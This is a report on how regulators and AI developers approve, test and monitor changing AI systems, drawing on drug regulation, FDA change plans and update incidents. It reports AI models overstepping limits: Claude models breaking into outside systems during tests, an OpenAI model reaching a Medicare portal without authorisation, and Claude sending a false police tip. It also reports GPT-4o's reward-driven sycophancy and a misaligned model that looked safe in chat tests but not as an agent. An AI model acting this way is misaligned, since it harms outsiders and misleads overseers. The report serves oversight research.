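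Chance adds to the problem. Suppose a developer proposes 20 updates that do nothing useful and tests each for improvement, with a 5% risk of wrongly approving it. The probability of at least one false approval is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%, if the tests are independent. A developer who keeps proposing changes will eventually get a useless one approved.

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies for a program that sorts patients into ill and healthy. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version could be up to 5 points worse on either measure but had to be better on at least one. In one simulation the proposed versions gradually got worse. In another they improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows average sensitivity at the end:

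| Approval policy | Versions gradually get worse | Versions get better and worse by turns |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Compare with every approved version and limit total errors | 0.78 | 0.80 |

When each new version was compared only with the latest approved one, sensitivity fell from 0.79 to 0.72, and specificity fell by about as much. Comparing with the original version prevented this decline but allowed the program to lose later improvements. Only comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

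### What the remedies require

Feng and colleagues limit false approvals by treating the risk of error as a budget. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals could not exceed 0.2 over a window of about 15 rounds of proposals. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when that test drops out of the window. In a simpler example, a developer could divide a 20% budget equally among 20 updates, giving each a 1% risk. The chance of at least one false approval would then be 18%, compared with 64% if each update had a 5% risk.

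Stricter tests need more data. Detecting a real drop in failures from 3% to 2% would take about 5,700 prompts per version with a 1% threshold, instead of 3,800 with a 5% threshold, if the test is to succeed 80% of the time. Stricter tests can also delay approval of real improvements. In a simulation where every update was much better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.75 under the strict policy and 0.79 when every update was approved immediately. A variation on the policy rewards developers for substantial improvements by returning some of the budget whenever a version proves clearly better than an earlier benchmark.

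These guarantees hold only while the patients and the data stay much the same. When the researchers let conditions change so that a bad update could look good for a while, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for never updating. The follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem. Feng and colleagues also suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between, because no automatic policy they studied could control errors forever without delaying good updates.

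Applying this to a chatbot would be harder. To compare new versions with approved ones, the developer would have to keep every approved version working, along with its system prompt, scaffold and settings. The developer and the regulator would also have to agree on what to measure. Two numbers can describe much of what matters about a program that sorts patients into ill and healthy, but Domingues and colleagues needed eight to describe one kind of damage to a language model, and they do not consider the list complete.

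### Reusing the same test

Developers often run the same test on successive versions. This makes results easy to compare, but each result also influences what the developer changes next, so later versions can score better on the test without being safer in use.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate versions, all with a true failure rate of 3%, on the same 1,000 prompts. If their failures vary independently, the luckiest candidate will typically fail on about 2% of the prompts. The developer would naturally release that one and report a one-third reduction in failures, although it would fail on about 3% of a new set of prompts.

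Test material can also leak into the product. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* relays a report that the official scaffold for one customer-service benchmark included worked examples that overlapped with the test. Training on prompts that merely resemble a test can have a similar effect. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

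*RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of prompts, which shows whether old problems have returned, and a fresh set. Feng and colleagues mention another option from machine-learning competitions, where organisers can limit what each score reveals about the hidden test data, for example by adding a little random noise or by announcing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. The same test can then be reused for longer, but it still covers only the situations its designers thought of.

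Feng and colleagues' own policies use only data collected after a version has been proposed, so the developer cannot have tailored the version to those data. Someone then has to establish the right answer for each new case. A specialist can do this for a program that reads brain scans by looking at the image. For an early cancer blood test that the American company GRAIL was developing, the right answer was whether a doctor diagnosed cancer within the next 30 months.

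## Whether monitoring can find a harm before the version is replaced

AI developers, like drug regulators, have to watch a product in use to find what testing missed. Regulators usually have years to do this, but an AI developer may replace a version before enough evidence about it has come in.

### Estimating the time to detection

A rough estimate of how long it takes to detect a harm is

T = k ÷ (n × p × r) + latency + time to investigate

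where n is the number of exposures a day, p is the chance that one exposure causes the harm, r is the share of harms that somebody reports, and k is the number of reports analysts need before they suspect the product. On an average day the product harms n × p people, and n × p × r reports arrive, so k reports take k ÷ (n × p × r) days. Latency delays all the reports, because even the first person exposed seems well until it has passed. Investigators then need time to establish whether the product is to blame.

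The two cases below are illustrative, with invented numbers, and leave out the time to investigate:

| | Drug | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 100,000 new patients a year | 100 million conversations a day |
| Chance of harm per exposure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| People harmed | 10 a year | 10 a day |
| Share reported | 10% | 1% |
| Reports | 1 a year | 1 every 10 days |
| Time to five reports | 5 years | 50 days |
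| The same with a latency of one year | 6 years | 415 days |

The drug's five years is close to the real median of 4.2 years between a drug's approval and its first major safety action. Monitoring can find the AI service's harm much sooner because the service harms as many people in a day as the drug does in a year. The risk to each person is similar to the drug's, at a total of about 1 in 9,000 for someone who has three conversations a day for a year.

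Faster detection does not mean that fewer people are harmed before detection. With no latency, the number of people harmed by the time of the fifth report is the number of reports (k) divided by the share of harms that are reported (r), however many people use the product. That is 50 people for the drug and 500 for the AI service, because a smaller share of the AI service's harms is reported.

Chance also affects the wait when analysts need so few reports. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, there is an 80% chance that the fifth one about the AI service comes between day 24 and day 80. For the drug, the corresponding range is 2.4 to 8 years.

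Five reports are enough only if the harm hardly ever occurs without the product. Suppose the AI service receives one similar complaint a day for unrelated reasons. Over 400 days it would get about 400 unrelated complaints, give or take 20, and the real harm would add 40 more. The excess would reach twice the usual random variation only at that point, so the wait would be more than a year instead of 50 days. Anthropic had a similar problem in March 2026, when it could not at first distinguish complaints about Claude Code from normal variation in user feedback.

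### When the version is gone first

OpenAI replaced the current chat model in its API nine times in the year to November 2026, after between 13 and 62 days. Replacing a version stops new exposures to it, which limits how many reports about it can ever arrive. For the illustrative AI service with no latency, the chance of collecting five reports depends heavily on how long the version lasts:

| Version lifetime | Expected reports | Chance of at least five |
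|---|---|---|
| 13 days (OpenAI's shortest) | 1.3 | 1% |
| 43 days (OpenAI's median) | 4.3 | 43% |
| 62 days (OpenAI's longest) | 6.2 | 74% |
| 365 days | 36.5 | Almost 100% |

If a fault carries over into the next version, analysts can combine reports from both versions. They will probably find the fault eventually but may struggle to work out which update introduced it. If the next version happens to remove the fault, nobody may ever learn it existed, and a later update could bring it back.

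If a harm takes a year to appear, the wait to detect it grows by only a fifth for the drug, whose patients are still taking the same tablet, but becomes eight times as long for the AI service. If each version lasted 43 days, the service would be on its ninth version by the time the first version's harms began to appear, and about 430 people would already have had the conversations that harmed them.

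Businesses that use a dated snapshot keep the same model for a year or more, which leaves more time to find a harm. But each snapshot has fewer users than the whole service. At one million conversations a day, with the other numbers unchanged, it would take nearly 14 years to receive five reports.

Investigation adds time to all these figures. The FDA's procedure allows 8 to 15 months between a signal and the company's reply. Anthropic took about seven weeks to explain the Claude Code complaints, slightly longer than the median lifetime of OpenAI's chat models.

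### What a test with no failures rules out

Testers often see no cases of a harm. They can then use the statistical "rule of three" to work out how common it could still be. After N trials without a case, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ N.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If each trial has a chance p of causing the harm, the chance that N independent trials all pass without it is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that could plausibly have escaped notice:

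(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ N ≈ 3 ÷ N

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Similarly, a developer who runs 10,000 test prompts without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 3,300. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate just below that limit would mean about 30,000 failures a day.

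To rule out a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a case. The illustrative service handles that many in about seven hours. If the developer first released the version to 1% of users, collecting that many would take 30 days, or most of a typical version's lifetime.

The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble real use and someone would recognise the harm if they saw it. Seven hours of conversations cannot show whether a version causes a harm that takes a year to develop. The trials must also all use the same version, so an AI developer has to restart the count after a change unless it can show that the change does not affect the harm.

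### What AI developers can observe

Drug regulators rarely know exactly how many people have taken a drug, and they never hear about most of the harms. The developer of an online AI service can record every conversation and which version produced each answer. It can therefore calculate a rate of harm directly and search old records for a problem that nobody suspected at the time.

In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to pick out the relevant transcripts had missed some. In August, while gathering material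 for the evaluator METR, staff came across the missing transcripts and found a fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The transcripts came from the company's own tests and training, so the search does not show how well Anthropic could monitor its customers' use. Still, Anthropic could re-examine past model behavior on a scale that would be impossible with doses of a drug.

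The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of July, Anthropic had released three newer Opus models. The records made it possible to find the incident but did not ensure that anyone found it in time to affect the release.

Automated searches can help a developer find a larger share of harms. Suppose a program reads every conversation on the illustrative service and recognises half of the harmful ones. It would find five cases in a day, while voluntary reports would take 50 days to reveal as many. But if it also wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100,000, it would raise 1,000 false alarms a day, and reviewers would have to read about 200 flagged conversations to find each real case.

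Developers can also run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new version. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in age, health and habits, except for differences due to chance. Researchers studying a drug already on sale have to adjust for differences in these traits, and can never be sure they have succeeded. If a harm affected 100 of a million people on the old version and 200 of a million on the new one, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. But the developer has to be measuring that harm, and has to keep each group on its version until the harm appears.

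Finally, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw a version for all users within about a day. OpenAI used several of these advantages in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, a short one within days and a longer one on 2 May. Nearly everything known about the cause comes from these accounts, and outsiders have not been able to check them against the company's records.

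OpenAI intended the update to make ChatGPT's personality feel more intuitive. According to the longer account, the company had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The fault arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes answers and learns to favor the kind that score well. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory feature made the problem worse, though it had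 no evidence of a general effect.

The update went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on prepared questions | Maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the release |
| Hands-on use by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it slightly off |
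| A/B test with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and amount of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The testers who had doubts were mainly concerned about tone and style. The A/B test had the same weakness as the training, because it counted users' approval as a sign of success.

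OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Over the next two days it watched user feedback and internal measures, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

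Almost every term in the formula favoured quick detection. Hundreds of millions of people used the service, the fault was common, and anyone could see the flattery as soon as it appeared. A drug regulator would rarely learn of a fault and remove it within five days of a drug's first sale.

OpenAI quickly detected the model's behaviour, but the effects on people are harder to trace. Someone who quit a job that weekend because ChatGPT had praised the idea might not have regretted it until months later. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people were harmed.

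OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results were good, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In the shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would take longer to measure than a weekend's ratings, and the version might be replaced before the measurement was complete.

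### Harms that monitoring can miss

A person can approve of every answer a chatbot gives and still be worse off after six months. If the chatbot gradually makes them dependent on it, for example, their ratings may rise as the harm grows. To detect this, the developer would have to follow people over time and measure something other than their satisfaction.

Some harms are too small in each case for anyone to report. If a chatbot made each user slightly more confident in bad decisions, the total effect could be large, but r in the formula would be close to zero and the expected wait would be very long. Only comparing two large groups of users could reveal such an effect, and both groups would have to stay on their assigned versions while it developed.

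A log also leaves out what happens after the conversation. If a man stops taking his medicine on a chatbot's advice and falls ill three weeks later, the hospital has a record of the illness and the developer has a record of the advice, but neither can easily connect them. Matching the records would require the patient's cooperation or access to very private information. With a downloaded model, the developer usually has no log, because the conversations take place on other people's computers.

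Even when a person suspects the chatbot, it can be hard to tell which version caused the harm. If versions have a median lifetime of 43 days, someone who uses a service regularly for six months will encounter at least four. The harm could come from one of them, from all of them or from a memory feature that carries material from old conversations into new ones. A doctor can identify most drugs from the name and dose, but can't identify the chatbot version from the name "ChatGPT". The developer may be able to work out which versions the person used.

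Accounts of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions illustrate the difficulty. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* summarised the sycophancy episode in response to a *New York Times* article about people whose mental health had deteriorated after long exchanges with a chatbot. Similar stories had circulated before the April update. The update may have worsened the problem, but restoring the previous version could not have removed a problem that already existed. Individual stories also cannot show how often this happens, or how many of those people would have become ill anyway.

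### Two incidents that took months to disclose

Two cases from 2026 show how long a developer can take to find and report something that its own records contain. In June an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the police in Philadelphia. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026):

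| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| The developer finds it | By 12 August | 28 September |
| The developer tells those affected | 10 September | 7 October |
| Incident to discovery | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Discovery to notification | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

The total times are almost the same, but in OpenAI's case more of the time passed between discovery and notification. OpenAI emailed a general address for security tips, and the Australian agency noticed the email a day later, on 11 September.

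Neither incident arose in public use. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the Medicare breach happened during the company's internal training and evaluation. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was experimental, was not intended for release and lacked some of the safeguards in public products. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the police tip form while making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

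The cases therefore provide little evidence of how quickly either company would notice a harm to its customers. They do weaken the assumption that complete records lead to quick detection, since a log speeds up detection only once a person or a program checks it for the right signs. Neither case involved latency, and one report would have been enough to start an investigation, yet OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed earlier activity after another incident in July.

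The two cases also show that surveillance can miss harms if it starts only at release. Unlike a drug in a laboratory, an AI agent with internet access can harm a stranger in another country before any customer has used it.

### Whether fast correction protects users

Developers can answer some of these concerns by pointing to how quickly they fix faults. OpenAI accepts that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use, and says it will keep fixing problems quickly. If no test can catch every fault, how long a fault stays in use may matter as much as the chance of releasing it.

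Correcting a harm faster can have a large benefit when a service has many users. The illustrative AI service harms 10 people a day, so it would harm about 2,400 more during an eight-month delay after detection. The illustrative drug would harm about seven more over the same period. Making every correction follow the timetable for drug label changes would therefore do far more damage with AI than with drugs. The AI service needs a faster response partly because a faulty update can reach so many people at once.

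The objection is that a correction is itself a new version, and often a hurried one. OpenAI had only hours to test the system prompt it introduced on that Sunday night in April. Anthropic spent several weeks testing its instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short, and still missed the drop in performance. Each change in the April update had looked good on its own, so testing a correction by itself may not reveal how it will interact with the rest of the system.

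The risk depends on the kind of fault a correction might introduce. If one correction in ten causes another fault that is just as visible, the developer can correct that one quickly too. Each original fault then leads to an average of only about 1.1 faults, counting the original, so quick correction is clearly worthwhile. A hidden fault with a latency of one year is more serious. If it persisted through later versions of the illustrative service, it would harm about 4,150 people before the fifth report.

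Suppose the developer could spend 30 days testing a correction while the known fault remained in use, and the delay would harm 300 people. If the tests lowered the chance of a hidden fault in the correction from 10% to 5%, they would prevent harm to about 210 people on average, so the developer should release the correction at once. If they lowered it to 2%, they would prevent harm to about 330, so the developer should wait. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so a developer can easily assume that releasing quickly is safer.

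Restoring an earlier version often avoids this choice. It ends the known harm quickly, and the developer has already seen how that version behaves in use. Engineers can then test a permanent repair under less pressure. OpenAI used both approaches. It introduced a new prompt, an untested change, on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Frequent corrections also cut short the evidence about each version they replace. If the illustrative service changed every week, the chance of collecting five reports about any one version would be less than 1 in 1,000. Developers can limit this loss by recording exactly what changed and by leaving a random group of users on the old version if it has no known serious fault.

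Restoring an old version works best for faults that appear quickly. OpenAI had to go back only one version, which it had been running until a few days before. If a slow harm were found after 415 days, the last version without the fault could be nine or ten updates old. The developer might no longer be able to run it, and it would lack every security fix made since. If people had downloaded the faulty weights, the developer could publish a replacement but could not make anyone install it.

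## How medical regulators approve AI that will change

A drug company can usually leave an approved product alone, but the maker of a medical AI program may have to change it to keep it accurate. *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) describes the dilemma this creates for regulators. If they approve only the version they have reviewed, every improvement has to wait for another review, but if they approve a program that can go on learning, they allow the sale of versions that nobody has tested.

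They wanted regulators to concentrate on continuous monitoring and rely less on makers' plans for future changes. The FDA built its system around such plans and has been cautious about programs that keep learning in use. As of November 2024 it had not approved any such device, according to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate.

### From a 2019 proposal to a 2022 law

Most medical AI reaches the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the FDA clears a device after its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. For years a cleared AI model was effectively locked, because retraining it required a new submission with most of the work of the first, as Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating AI Adaptation*.

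In 2019 the FDA suggested a way round this in a discussion paper. A maker would describe the changes it planned and how it would make them, and the FDA would review both along with the device. Change plans appeared as early as 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. Congress authorised them in December 2022 through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, and the FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later.

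Under the 2022 law, a maker can carry out a change described in an approved plan without a new submission. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot get a weak product approved by promising to improve it. A later product that claims equivalence to a device changed under a plan must match the version the FDA originally cleared. This rule limits the gradual decline known as bio-creep, but only for new submissions. For changes made under a plan, protection against bio-creep depends on the standard written into the plan.

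### The three parts of a change plan

A change plan describes the changes, sets out the methods for making and testing them, and assesses their likely effects. Suppose a company sells a program that checks adults' chest X-rays for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's queue. The program misses more cases on images from a new type of X-ray machine, so the company wants to retrain it. Its plan might include the following:

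| Part | Entry in the invented plan |
|---|---|
| Changes described | Up to two retrainings a year on more X-rays of adults, including images from new machines; the program's task stays the same |
| Methods for making and testing them | Collect images from at least five hospitals and keep some for testing only; find at least 90% of collapsed lungs at every hospital, old and new; wrongly flag no more than 10% of other X-rays; tell users what has changed |
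| Assessment of effects | Fewer missed cases on new machines, but a risk of more missed cases on old ones, which the separate test at each hospital should reveal |

The company then retrains the program on 20,000 images. The program finds 92% of collapsed lungs on X-rays from the new machines, up from 84%, and at least 91% at each of the original hospitals. False alarms stay within the limit. The change is within the plan, so the company records the results, updates the instructions and releases the new version without going back to the FDA.

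If the program had found only 87% at one of the original hospitals, the company could not have released it under the plan. The company also could not have lowered the limit to 85% after seeing the result, because the FDA had approved the limit in advance and would have to review any change.

The plan covers only adults, so extending the program to children would be outside it, however well the program did in tests. A version that told doctors an X-ray was normal would also be outside the plan, because the original program only changes the order in which radiologists look at images, and they still look at all of them.

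### How often cleared devices have changed

Wu and colleagues measured how often makers updated AI devices before change plans were common. They took the FDA's list of AI devices up to October 2022, added follow-up clearances to July 2023, and linked submissions in which a maker compared a new version with its own earlier product. The resulting dataset covered 416 devices with 567 clearances or approvals in total.

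Of the 416 devices, 101 had at least one reported update, but only six had reported retraining on new data. Many devices were too new to have had much chance of an update, so the researchers used a statistical method that allows for different lengths of follow-up:

| Age of device | Estimated share with any update | Estimated share retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 1.4% |
| 4 years | 30% | 1.7% |
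| 7 years | 35% | 1.7% |

The median gap between an approval and the next update was 17 months, and the shortest was three and a half months. For OpenAI's chat models, the median was 43 days.

The most common update, found in 55 devices, added a new task to an existing product. One program for detecting wrist fractures, for example, was extended to ankles and elbows. Wu and colleagues infer that makers have a stronger commercial reason to advertise new features than to retrain a model that already sells. Retraining also requires paying for data, computing and expert labelling, and many of these companies had few customers.

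The true retraining rate may be higher. The makers of another 22 devices changed the model but did not specify how, and changes that needed no new submission would not appear in the public record. Change plans widen this gap because the better a plan works, the fewer submissions the maker files. Outsiders therefore need another way to find out which version a hospital is using.

### Retraining can make a program worse elsewhere

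Wu and colleagues also tested what retraining does, using pneumothorax as their example. Their X-rays came from Stanford Health Care, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. They trained a model on images from one hospital, tested it at another, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 images from the second hospital and tested it at both.

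They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| First hospital | New hospital | AUC at the new hospital, before and after | AUC at the first hospital, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
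| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

After retraining, all six models scored higher at the new hospital and lower at the first one. The average loss was 0.18, more than twice the average gain. All six would have passed under a change plan that tested only the new hospital. The invented plan applies its 90% limit at every hospital to prevent this.

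The losses might have been smaller with a different method. The researchers adjusted all the weights using only the new hospital's images. Mixing in some of the old images might have helped the models keep what they had learned. The experiment also tested only one type of model on one disease.

Another remedy is to give each hospital its own version. When Wu and colleagues wrote their paper, the 510(k) rules did not allow retraining for individual sites. The FDA's final guidance now lets a maker include local changes in a plan, so the program at Stanford could differ from the one in Boston. Separate versions avoid the trade-off between hospitals, but each version has fewer patients in whom a rare harm could appear.

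The table also shows why leaving a program alone is not always safe. Before any retraining, the model from NIH scored 0.835 on that hospital's patients but only 0.645 on Beth Israel's. Wu and colleagues cite research finding that a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, also performed much worse at a new hospital than its maker had initially reported.

### The evidence before clearance

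Medical AI often enters use with less clinical evidence than a new drug. Only 34 of 1,357 cleared AI devices (2.5%) could be linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and follows them from then on, according to an August 2026 article in *PLOS Digital Health*. The count excludes unregistered trials, and makers can use stored images rather than a prospective trial to test a program that sorts X-rays.

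However, stored images cannot show how doctors will respond to a program. Wu and colleagues cite earlier software for reading mammograms, which improved detection in clinical evaluations. Later studies found limited benefit for women, partly because of how doctors used the software and partly because hospitals had moved from film to digital images.

In October 2025 a petitioner asked the FDA to exempt certain radiology programs from the 510(k) procedure. The FDA refused in a letter of 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The agency also rejected the idea that makers' own monitoring plans could replace its review. Four months later, it raised a related possibility for generative AI.

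### When another company updates the model

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, but none that uses generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), its parent department told MedTech Dive. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a blog post from a consultancy for device makers, describes an apparent exception. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in which a language model talks to patients while a fixed protocol operates behind it. The two sources may define a generative device differently.

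On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It contains 26 questions for the public but no new policy. According to the paper, the agency has not decided whether existing law would allow everything in it.

One of the main problems is that many companies will build devices on another company's model. If OpenAI or Anthropic changes the model, the device may change too, even though its maker has done nothing. The maker may also know little about how the developer trained the new model or what its weaknesses are.

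A maker can reduce the problem by choosing a dated snapshot of a model, but the developer will eventually retire it, in Anthropic's case with as little as 60 days' notice. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) submission within 90 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. A maker that waited for the notice could lose the old model before the FDA had decided on the new one. To avoid this, the maker would need to start testing a successor soon after the successor is released. It could instead use a model with downloadable weights. Nobody else could change its copy, but it would have to run and secure the model itself.

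Change plans fit this situation poorly. The pneumothorax company knows which images it will add and what it wants them to improve, but a company that builds on someone else's model cannot describe how next year's model will differ from this year's. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that modifications to generative AI, including changes to prompts and to how a device looks up information, may be difficult to specify fully in advance.

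The maker can still specify the tests. The FDA suggests using the tests done before approval as a baseline and repeating them after a change. These tests would cover the device as users will receive it, not just the underlying model. The proposed tests cover ten areas, including whether the device recognises an emergency, stays within its intended use, expresses uncertainty and gives consistent answers when someone rewords a question.

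A plan of this kind depends much more on its tests. Two error rates at each hospital cover most of what matters for the pneumothorax program, but a device that talks to patients can fail in many more ways. It might pass in all ten areas and still get worse at something the tests leave out.

The maker also has to detect when the model has changed. Contracts can require notice of changes, and regular tests can catch unannounced ones. The Innolitics post describes a 2024 question to the FDA about whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough. A nightly test costs little but can miss small or rare changes.

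The FDA has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files on their models. A file might describe the training data, known weaknesses, safeguards and the developer's commitments to notify others of updates. With permission, device makers could refer to the file without seeing everything in it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA the capsule's ingredients without revealing them to the drug company that uses it.

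The comparison works for confidentiality but less well for stability, because a capsule maker supplies the same capsule for years, while a file on a language model could be out of date within months. Developers also have little reason to take part, because medicine is not their main business and the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA acknowledges the weak incentive and asks what would make such files useful.

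### Trading early evidence for later monitoring

The paper also raises the question of whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the monitoring methods under consideration: repeating the original tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

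The case for accepting less testing before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterward is strongest where the early tests are least informative, as with conversational devices. Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, argues that monitoring catches failures that no study before sale could predict, and that expensive early studies can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Its customers would save money under the proposal, but it is right about the limits of a single early study.

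The risk of the trade depends on how much early evidence the regulator gives up. If a device makes no serious errors in 3,000 test cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.1%, by the rule of three. After only 300 such cases, it could be as high as 1%. For a device used on 1,000 patients a day, those upper limits work out to an average of one and ten serious errors a day, respectively.

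Monitoring can then find the errors, but how many patients they affect first depends on the share of outputs that clinicians check. If clinicians review a random 1% of outputs and recognise every serious error they see, the device will have made an average of 100 serious errors by the time they find the first one. This average is the same for common and rare errors, because rare errors take proportionally longer to find. Reviewing 10% of outputs would reduce it to ten.

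The trade therefore makes sense for errors that do little damage and that reviewers can easily recognise. The FDA's proposed way of rating risk could help separate these cases from others. It is based on how independently a device acts, from offering information to acting without supervision, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. For example, advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advice about changing an insulin dose is high-risk, even if the device only provides information and the patient makes the change.

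The FDA's guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of devices already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness. But the agency has been reluctant to use that option, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, adds that current quality rules call for new checks when a maker changes the design, but a generative device might get worse without any distinct change.

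Babic and colleagues would probably welcome more emphasis on monitoring. But the April letter shows that the FDA still thinks monitoring has limits, even for programs with a much narrower task. The letter is compatible with the August proposal, because the petition would have removed the review before sale, while the proposal would keep it and allow more uncertainty.

### Comments from industry, hospitals and patients

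The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, supported the two-part approach to risk but warned against turning it into a grid with sharp boundaries. It argued that companies would design products around the boundaries instead of the actual risks if a small difference in classification brought much heavier duties. It also objected to treating a device as riskier simply because patients use it.

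Groups representing doctors and hospitals were more concerned about who would be responsible. They want developers to answer for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

The same groups had disagreed in late 2025, when the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. That request drew more than 100 comments, which MedTech Dive summarised:

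| Group | Position on monitoring |
|---|---|
| AdvaMed, a trade body for device makers | Use existing quality rules; new requirements could duplicate them and harm both safety and innovation |
| Medical Device Manufacturers Association | Special monitoring only in special circumstances; perhaps none for locked models |
| American Hospital Association | Makers should monitor, with more checks for riskier devices; some rural hospitals lack the staff |
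| American College of Surgeons | Monitoring is needed, but it is the maker's job, not the surgeon's |
| Patients and their advocates | Tell patients when a model changes, and count extra visits, delays and distress as harms |

The manufacturers' argument about locked models is weak. A program that never changes can still become less accurate when it is used with new patients or machines, as the NIH model did at Beth Israel. Locking a model makes monitoring easier because all the evidence concerns one version, but someone still has to collect that evidence.

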